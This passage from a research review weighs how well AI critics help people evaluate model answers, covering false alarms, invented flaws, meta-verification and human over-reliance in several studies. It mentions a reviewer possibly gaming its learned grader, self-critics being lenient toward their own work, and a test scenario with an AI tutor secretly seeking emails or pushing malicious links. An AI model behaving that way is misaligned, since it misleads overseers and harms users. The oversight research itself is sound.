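The critic is the same in every row. When half the answers are flawed, the evaluator investigates one false alarm for every four real flaws. When a tenth are flawed, there are more than two false alarms for every real flaw. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is flawed, $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

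So a critic becomes less useful as author models improve, unless it improves too. If only a tenth of the answers are flawed, this critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20 percent to about 2 percent to keep its precision at 80 percent. The example also assumes that recall stays at 80 percent, which is optimistic because a better author model's remaining errors are likely to be harder to find.

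When GPT-4o judged HumanEval programs with a plain yes-or-no prompt, 79 percent of its rejections were right on a set in which half the programs were buggy. If only a tenth had been buggy and the error rates had stayed the same, 29 percent of its rejections would have been right. With a prompt that also asked for a fix, that figure would have been 13 percent.

The same problem occurs within a single long answer. The canal history contains about a hundred statements, two of them flawed. A critic that detects each flaw 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags 2 percent of the sound statements would report, on average, 1.6 real flaws and about two invented ones.

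When flawed answers are rarer, meanwhile, an answer the critic doesn't flag is more likely to be sound. The share of unflagged answers that contain a missed flaw falls from a fifth when half of all answers are flawed to less than 3 percent when a tenth are. An evaluator with many good answers and little time might therefore get more from a critic by skipping the answers it passes than by trusting its flags. But this makes it tempting to stop checking, and Trębacz and colleagues already worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

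### Naming the wrong flaw

A critic can also correctly judge an answer to be flawed but describe a flaw that isn't there, which sends the evaluator to the wrong place. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure this with five collections of long answers. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth is a mixed set covering law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which answers were correct and recorded the errors in most of the flawed ones. Each model tested had to decide whether an answer was flawed and describe any error, and another model compared its description with the expert's.

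The table gives the best score by any model. The first measure is an F1 score that treats correct answers as the positive class. The second is the share of flawed items for which the model named the error the expert had recorded.

| Collection | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the expert's error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Difficult science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
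| Theorem-based questions | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% |
| Python arguments with a right verdict and wrong reasons | – | 40% |

The two columns use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often critics invent flaws. Comparing models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o told correct answers from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at naming the error. Tests that score only verdicts would not have shown this difference.

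The task in the last row is the closest to judging a critique. Each item is an argument that reaches the right conclusion about a program but misidentifies what is wrong with it, and the model has to explain where the argument fails. The best model succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for human experts. Both people and models seem inclined to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is right.

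These figures don't measure invented flaws alone, because a model also scored nothing if it called the answer correct or found a real error that the expert hadn't recorded. The grader was a Claude model, which Recchia and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured some styles of description. Many of the errors were written for the test.

A mismatch with the expert can also be harmless. Jin and Chen found that when models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the recorded bug type only 38 to 75 percent of the time, but almost always described the symptoms correctly. In one example, a loop for counting digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation labels this missing logic, while the official label is a wrong value. But the explanation also identifies the faulty condition and the correct stopping point, which is all a programmer needs.

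### Comments that programmers reject

Programmers' replies to automatic code reviewers give some idea of how common false reports are in ordinary work. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, to which developers had replied. The developers accepted 36.4 percent, rejected 56.3 percent and discussed the rest with colleagues. The most common reason for rejection, accounting for 24 percent of all the comments studied, was that the problem didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit gave a "critical" warning of an endless loop in code that loads successive pages, but the loop would end because the server determined whether another page existed.

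Almost as many comments, also about 24 percent, were valid suggestions that the developer didn't want, because they had taken the shortcut deliberately or preferred their own style. Checking the facts would not have removed these comments, because ruling them out required knowing what the developer intended. An evaluator has a similar problem when a critic faults a deliberately short answer for leaving something out.

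The figures don't measure CodeRabbit's overall precision, because developers replied to fewer than one in ten of its comments and may have quietly followed or ignored the others. GPT-5.1 classified nearly all the replies, and developers can be mistaken when they call a comment wrong. The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, so the reviewer was improving.

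Newer reviewers catch many more bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 code changes from public projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in one of its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, was 47.7 percent. The limit of five reflects developers' limited attention, but the test measures only recall. A reviewer that gave one right comment and four invented ones would score as well as one that gave only the right comment. Every change also contained a bug, so the result can't show how often these reviewers flag bugs in sound code.

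### Filtering reports by score

A developer can have a model score each critique and hide those with low scores. This doesn't require a separate model, since Saunders and colleagues took the score from the same model that had written the answer and the critique. CriticGPT's scores came from a separate reward model. When McAleese and colleagues used those scores to choose which "flawless" answers people should recheck, the highest-scored critiques were less likely to contain a hallucinated problem.

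The filter can be much smaller than the critic. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict from a comment whether a developer would reject it. The best reached an F1 score of 76 percent, while large models given only instructions reached at most 64 percent. But such a filter learns what people tend to reject rather than what is false, so it could hide a true comment because it resembles others that developers found annoying, or pass a false one because it sounds like good advice.

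### A second check of each alleged flaw

A more direct remedy is to take each reported flaw and ask whether it exists. Shao and colleagues call this meta-verification, and it is the judgement they added to their proof reviewer's reward to discourage invented errors. Mathematicians graded a sample of the reviewer's reports as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the listed errors were real and justified the reviewer's score for the proof. The researchers trained a second model to predict these grades and multiplied its output into the reviewer's reward:

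$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose the reviewer correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 but lists only errors that don't exist. Before the change, its reward was $1 \times 1 = 1$. Now the reward is also multiplied by $R_{\text{meta}}$, which is 0 here, so the accurate score can't make up for the invented errors.

The average grade for the reviewer's reports rose, but the reviewer had been trained to score well with the same model that gave those grades. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what that model grades highly. In the researchers' later checks, automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, which gives some reassurance.

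After training on both reviewing proofs and checking reviews (meta-verification), the reviewer could do both, so the second check no longer needed a separate model. In the final system, a single model wrote proofs, reviewed them and checked the reviews. To label a new proof, the system produced several independent reviews and checked each alleged error several times. It accepted an objection only if most of the checks confirmed it, and a low score only if enough reviews with that score passed the checks.

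This works well for proofs because the proof itself contains what is needed to settle an objection. It would work less well when the critic raises a false alarm because it has learned something false. If a critic has learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1871, it will object to an answer that correctly gives 1869, and further checks by the same model will tend to confirm the objection. In such cases, the second check needs either a checker with different knowledge or a source to consult.

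### Running the code and opening the source

Evidence can settle a dispute between the answer and its critic whichever model wrote the critique. Jin and Chen used the model's own proposed fix for this. When a model rejected a program and rewrote it, their filter ran both versions on a set of tests:

- If both versions passed and behaved alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter reversed the rejection.
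- If the original passed and the fix failed, the model had damaged a working program, and the filter again reversed the rejection.
- If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood.
- If both failed, the model tried again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view.

The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent on HumanEval and from 69.0 to 28.9 percent on MBPP, another set of short tasks. False acceptances rose slightly for most models because some buggy programs passed the tests.

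The method needed no separate critic, but it depended heavily on tests. Some were the benchmark's own, which come close to being an answer key, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. A developer reviewing new code would often have only model-written tests. It is still useful to make the critic commit to a claim that a check could show to be wrong. A critic of the canal history could be required to quote the passage that contradicts the answer, or to state that the cited page gives no distances. A program or another session could then search the page, and the system would discard comments that failed this check before the evaluator saw them.

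### Asking for fewer comments

Changing only the instructions can make a critic raise fewer false alarms. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models rejected correct code less often when they first listed what the code had to do and then checked each item. Pushing a critic to find more flaws has the opposite effect. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared a reviewer that read a code change once with one that repeatedly looked for bugs it had missed. The repeated search produced more noise (wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comments), but the single reading missed some bugs.

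Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall in OpenAI's deployed code reviewer because they expected programmers to bypass a noisy one. Instructions ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and individual projects can set their own level. Such instructions only trade recall against precision, whereas special training and access to the repository improved both. Giving the reviewer more computation mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

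All of this worked with a reviewer built on the same underlying model as the code writer, Codex. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer has so far remained about as effective on Codex's code as on human-written code, judging by how often its comments lead to edits. We can't tell from the edit rate whether the reviewer invents more flaws in one kind of code than in the other. Comments on Codex's code lead to edits somewhat less often, which could mean that more of them are false alarms or that people overseeing an agent ignore more true comments.

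### Whether self-critics or separate critics invent more

For critiques that people read, the CriticGPT experiment comes closest to showing whether self-critique or a separately trained critic invents more flaws. ChatGPT, when prompted to review code that ChatGPT had written, hallucinated more than the trained critic did. But both critics started from the same checkpoint, so the difference reflects training, and possibly search, rather than separate weights.

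The evidence on outside critics comes from two studies of verdicts and labels, neither of which counted invented flaws in written critiques. In tests on medical images by Jin, Zhao and colleagues, models favoured their own answers, whether right or wrong, so self-verifiers raised fewer false alarms than outside verifiers but missed more errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared GPT-4o's criticism of its own data labels with criticism by other models on six datasets. False alarms made up roughly 5 to 15 percent of each dataset, depending on how difficult and ambiguous the task was. The study used the best outside critic for each task, which favours outside critics because a developer choosing in advance wouldn't know which was best.

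Public code reviews don't settle the question either. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 code changes that one AI product wrote and the same or another product reviewed. Three of the four reviewers compared wrote 58 to 65 percent more comments, on average, on changes by their own product. GitHub's Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those of other products. This is weak evidence against leniency, because a small number of heavily criticised changes produced most of the difference, and the two groups of changes differed in size, language and project. Different products can also run on the same model. Above all, nobody checked whether the comments were correct.

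Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment that has not yet been run. They would plant known defects in realistic code changes, then compare reviewers built on the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one, counting both the defects found and the false alarms. To be useful to people who evaluate answers, the experiment would also need plenty of correct work and errors that the author model had made itself.

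## Whether critiques make the human's judgement better

A critic that finds many real flaws and invents few can still fail to improve an evaluator's judgement. People sometimes follow a critic when it is wrong (over-reliance) and sometimes ignore it when it is right (under-reliance). Help from a model can improve people's verdicts, but most of the gain comes from cases where the model is right, and some forms of help make people's verdicts worse when it is wrong. No published trial seems to have compared the verdicts of evaluators who read self-critiques with those of evaluators who read critiques from a separate model.

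### Contractors working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested people and their critic model, CriticGPT, separately and together. Some contractors reviewed code from scratch. Others started from a critique CriticGPT had written, and could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They mostly kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and seldom added any. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques.

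Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. These critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Changing the number of comments CriticGPT made didn't give the model alone as good a balance between being comprehensive and avoiding these errors. The contractors must have removed some false comments without losing many true ones.

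The contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's list of flaws and added little to it, so the teams probably caught few flaws that the model had missed. The filtering is useful, but a team is likely to share the critic's blind spots.

The experiment also measured the quality of the critique, not whether a verdict was correct. An evaluator who produces training data usually has to rate the answer, and a good critique doesn't guarantee a sensible rating. In the 2022 assistance experiment, for example, one contractor marked a critical error in a summary and then rated the summary 7 out of 7.

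McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would be to train models on judgements made with and without critiques, then compare the code those models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They note that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases from the judgements but introduce consistent biases of its own, which could make the training worse.

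### Ten ways to check a fact

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, did measure verdicts. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct verdicts. The assistant was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers had trained to check facts, so it was a trained critic from the same family as the model that wrote the sentences.

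The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. On those, the assistant was right 60.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Nine groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, and a tenth worked unaided. The table compares three of the ten groups.

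| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent figure follows from the other numbers in its row. Quotations without reasoning or verdicts were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the assistant was right, but made their judgements much less accurate when it was wrong. This happened even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the material could mislead.

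Jain and colleagues argue that quotations without a conclusion make people analyse the evidence for themselves. Without a verdict to agree with, a person has to decide whether the quotation supports the sentence. They add that the quotations may often have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* were likewise more accurate with retrieved passages than with a model's explanation.

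Another group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This form of debate caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either. People may have ignored it because it was twice as long as the next longest form of help.

### When a verdict is worth showing

These results suggest a simple way to compare forms of help. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the assistant is right, $g$ the number of points people gain in those cases, and $l$ the number they lose in the others. Then

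$$\text{change in accuracy} = a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

When people saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose by about 15 points where the assistant was right ($g$) and fell by about 16 where it was wrong ($l$). The assistant was right 60.5 percent of the time, so the overall gain was only about 2 points. When people saw only the quotations, $g$ was 8 points and $l$ was negative, meaning that people did slightly better even where the assistant was wrong. The overall gain was 6 points.

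If $g$ and $l$ stayed the same for a more reliable assistant, showing the verdict would become the better choice once the assistant was right about 74 percent of the time. That threshold is only illustrative, since $g$ and $l$ probably change with the difficulty of the sentences. But Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help worked better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. Switching between forms according to the assistant's confidence was no better than using one form throughout. On the sentences where fuller help worked best, the assistant alone was already more accurate than the people it was helping.

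The best procedure accepted the assistant's verdict when the assistant was confident and sent the remaining sentences to people who saw its quotations. With a majority vote among those people, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for unaided people and 87.7 percent for the assistant alone. Some of the last improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the final round.

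### Practice and pay

When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, unaided individuals had improved with practice from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage, and the full output with a confidence score now made them do significantly worse than working alone. A developer who tests a critic on new evaluators could therefore overestimate how much it will help experienced ones.

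Paying for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance. The researchers offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their verdicts right. On sentences that the assistant had misjudged, people working without help did better with the bonus, getting 67 percent right instead of 61. But people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those working without help, so a lack of effort can't fully explain why people follow bad advice.

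### Wrong suggestions on harder questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks, including reading long stories, solving logic puzzles, answering expert science questions and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. In one form of help, GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers to each question and briefly explained each. The researchers tested this on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence.

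| Model's first choice | Unaided people | People who saw two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Overall, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, barely above the model's 37.7 percent on its own. The gain was significant only on questions that the model had answered correctly. Participants adopted one of the model's two suggestions 77.0 percent of the time when its first choice was right and 61.0 percent of the time when it was wrong. When the first choice was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0 percent of the time, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, while those who rejected both were right 28.9 percent of the time.

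Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but the 61 percent figure doesn't by itself show that the suggestions did harm. People who saw them did at least as well on these questions as people who worked alone, most of whom were also wrong. The people who rejected the suggestions may also have known more about the subject.

Individual questions give clearer evidence of harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions in the full collection, both suggestions were wrong and most aided participants answered wrongly, although most unaided participants had been right. Some of these questions depended on subjective judgement, such as whether a cartoon caption was funny. Others were tedious, and participants could avoid the work by accepting a suggestion. When one of the suggestions was right but participants still answered wrongly, they often seemed to have focused on the first suggestion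 and discounted the second.

Participants saw candidate answers, not critiques. A critique that includes a correction is partly like a candidate answer, because an evaluator can copy the correction without checking it.

### Court filings

In a study of legal review, the gains from good advice clearly outweighed the losses from bad advice. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the other side, but it should first check that the filings meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this check in Los Angeles debt collection cases (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement, explains why, and links to the relevant quotations or tables in the filings.

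The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9 percent less time per requirement. Average accuracy across the seven requirements was about 88 percent for unaided students, 93 percent for the assistant alone and 94 percent for students using it.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although students working alone did slightly better on the same items. This over-reliance did little harm because mistakes were rare. If each piece of right advice helps people as much as each piece of wrong advice hurts them, an assistant that is right 93 percent of the time does about 13 times as much good as harm. The assistant in the Google DeepMind study was right only 60.5 percent of the time on the sentences people judged, so its verdicts could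 help much less.

Aided students did better partly because they caught more flaws. Of 18 requests that asked for more than the original complaint allowed, unaided students rejected 61 percent and aided students 94 percent. On most other requirements, the aid mainly reduced mistaken objections. When unaided students decided that the filings didn't support the balance owed, they were right 30 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for aided students.

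An ordinary critique might not have this second benefit, because it lists only flaws. An evaluator who wrongly suspects a sound sentence in the canal history might need to see the evidence for it. Worledge and colleagues gave students evidence for satisfied requirements as well as for failed ones.

The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 and reviewed documents that GPT-4.1 had not written, so neither leniency towards its own work nor errors shared with an author model could affect the result. The assistant was therefore more like an outside critic than a self-critic, but there was no self-critic to compare it with.

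### Adding an independent opinion

An outside critic gives the evaluator a second opinion, which may conflict with the answer more often than a self-critique would. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three preregistered experiments on how people respond to such conflicts. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative after seeing an AI model's recommendation. Some also saw a second opinion attributed to another person or another AI model.

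Lu, Wang and Yin found that when people always saw a second opinion alongside an AI model's recommendation, they followed the model's mistakes less often but also rejected more of its correct recommendations. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Both effects tended to be larger when the second opinion disagreed with the model more often, and they were similar whether people thought the second opinion came from a person or an AI. Many of the disagreements occurred when the model was right, which limited the benefit.

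The task was easy, and the second opinions gave only verdicts, so people couldn't check the reasoning behind them. Even so, the experiments suggest that telling evaluators a critic is independent won't make its advice more useful. The critic has to object mainly to wrong answers, or give evaluators enough evidence to recognise its mistaken objections.

Letting people ask for a second opinion may work better. In the third experiment, participants who requested one at least once relied less on the model's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct advice. This happened only when the second opinion usually agreed with the model. Because participants chose whether to ask, this comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

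### Judgements that start to resemble the model's

Over-reliance can also distort the data that developers use to measure or train a model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model then scored much higher when evaluated against those labels than against labels from people working without suggestions.

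If the author model's critiques influence an evaluator in the same way, its mistakes could enter the judgements that developers use to correct it. For example, an answer containing a false date might get a good rating partly because the model's own critique left out the error. An outside critic could also bias the judgements, but where the two make different errors, it would be less likely to leave the author model's mistakes uncorrected. This is an inference from the annotation study, which didn't involve critiques.

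### The missing comparison

Wen and colleagues come closest to testing self-critiques with people, but they did not include a separate critic. Across both model sizes and both subjects, mathematics and English, people got 165 out of 256 right when the model's answers came with self-critiques, compared with 159 when they did not. Accuracy fell only for the larger model on English questions, from 67 to 64 percent.

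People's confidence didn't closely follow their accuracy. With the smaller model's self-critiques, they got two more mathematics questions right out of 64, and their average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. With the same model's self-critiques, they got five more English questions right, but their confidence hardly changed.

A small interview study points to a similar risk when people consult the same model for longer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while answering questions with a model's help. When they could then prompt the model themselves, they submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Participants said that inconsistencies between a model's responses, among other things, affected how much they relied on it. The researchers designed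 the study to find such influences, not to measure their size.

*ACT as Human* reports that a data-labelling system performed better when one model criticised another's labels than when a model criticised its own. The comparison measures the performance of the whole system, so it doesn't show whether either kind of critique helps a reader judge better.

OpenAI's deployed code reviewer provides evidence from everyday work. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted code changes later needed bug fixes, and that more than 80 percent of programmers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. This suggests critiques can improve people's final decisions even when the critic shares its underlying model with the code writer. But they had no comparison group, and other changes in how OpenAI writes software could have contributed.

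A direct trial would give different groups of evaluators the same answers with no critique, a self-critique or a critique from a separate model, and compare their verdicts. It would need to be much larger than most of the experiments above. To detect a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly this many independent judgements:

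$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

An experiment needs about 1,250 judgements in each condition to reliably detect a difference between accuracies of 70 and 75 percent. Wen and colleagues had 64 in each, so their experiment could have missed a difference large enough to matter to a developer.

### Which flaws the evaluator would miss

Without such a trial, anyone choosing a critic has to rely partly on inference. The correlation formula used earlier covers the errors of two models, but it doesn't account for the flaws an evaluator tends to miss. A critic helps most when it reports those flaws.

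In this invented example, 100 answers each contain one flaw. An evaluator would find 40 of the flaws without help, and accepts every true report from a critic. Critic A reports 50 of the flaws, including 36 that the evaluator would have found anyway. Critic B reports only 40, but the evaluator would have found just 10 of these. The table shows how many flaws the evaluator finds with each critic, depending on how carefully they search the answers in which the critic found nothing.

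| Evaluator's own search when the critic reports nothing | Flaws found with critic A | Flaws found with critic B |
|---|---|---|
| As careful as before | 54 | 70 |
| Half as effective | 52 | 55 |
| None | 50 | 40 |

Critic B has lower recall, but it is much better than critic A for an evaluator who keeps searching, while critic A is better for one who stops. An evaluator who assumes the critic has missed nothing therefore loses most of the benefit of a critic whose strengths differ from their own. The example leaves out false alarms, which could change the result for either critic.

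Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on how people's and models' errors overlap. Across their tasks, the model was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9 percent of questions, but the pattern varied by task. In one collection of conversations, where an AI tutor sometimes had a hidden aim, people noticed when the tutor was trying to get someone's email address, and the model detected technical threats such as suspicious links. Someone reviewing these conversations would gain more from a critic good at finding suspicious links than from one good at finding attempts at persuasion.

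No one seems to have measured whether people miss the same flaws that a self-critic misses. This overlap is plausible for false facts that the author model learned in training, such as the wrong date for a canal, because an evaluator who doesn't know the date has no reason to doubt it either.

### When silence reads as approval

A self-critique could also make the evaluator less likely to find such an error. If it criticises the canal history only for neglecting the crisis of 1956 and for two clumsy sentences, the evaluator may conclude that the model checked the dates and found them correct. The same could happen with any critic, but the risk is greater with a self-critic if it shares the author's false beliefs or is lenient towards its own work. This too is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether a self-critique that omits a flaw makes people less likely to notice it.

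Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments shows how a model's choice of what to examine can hide the real problem. GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked people for help with those it was unsure about. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a user click a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the apparent subject of the conversation, and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this form of help, the final answer was wrong on every test question about deception, although unaided people had got some of them right. There were only a few such questions, and the failures weren't entirely the participants' own, because GPT-5-mini combined the smaller answers into the final one.

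A critic could reduce this risk by stating what it has checked and what it hasn't, as the court assistant did by going through every requirement. For the canal history, it could quote its source for each date and say that it hadn't opened the page cited for the length of the voyage, so the evaluator would know that citation still needed checking.
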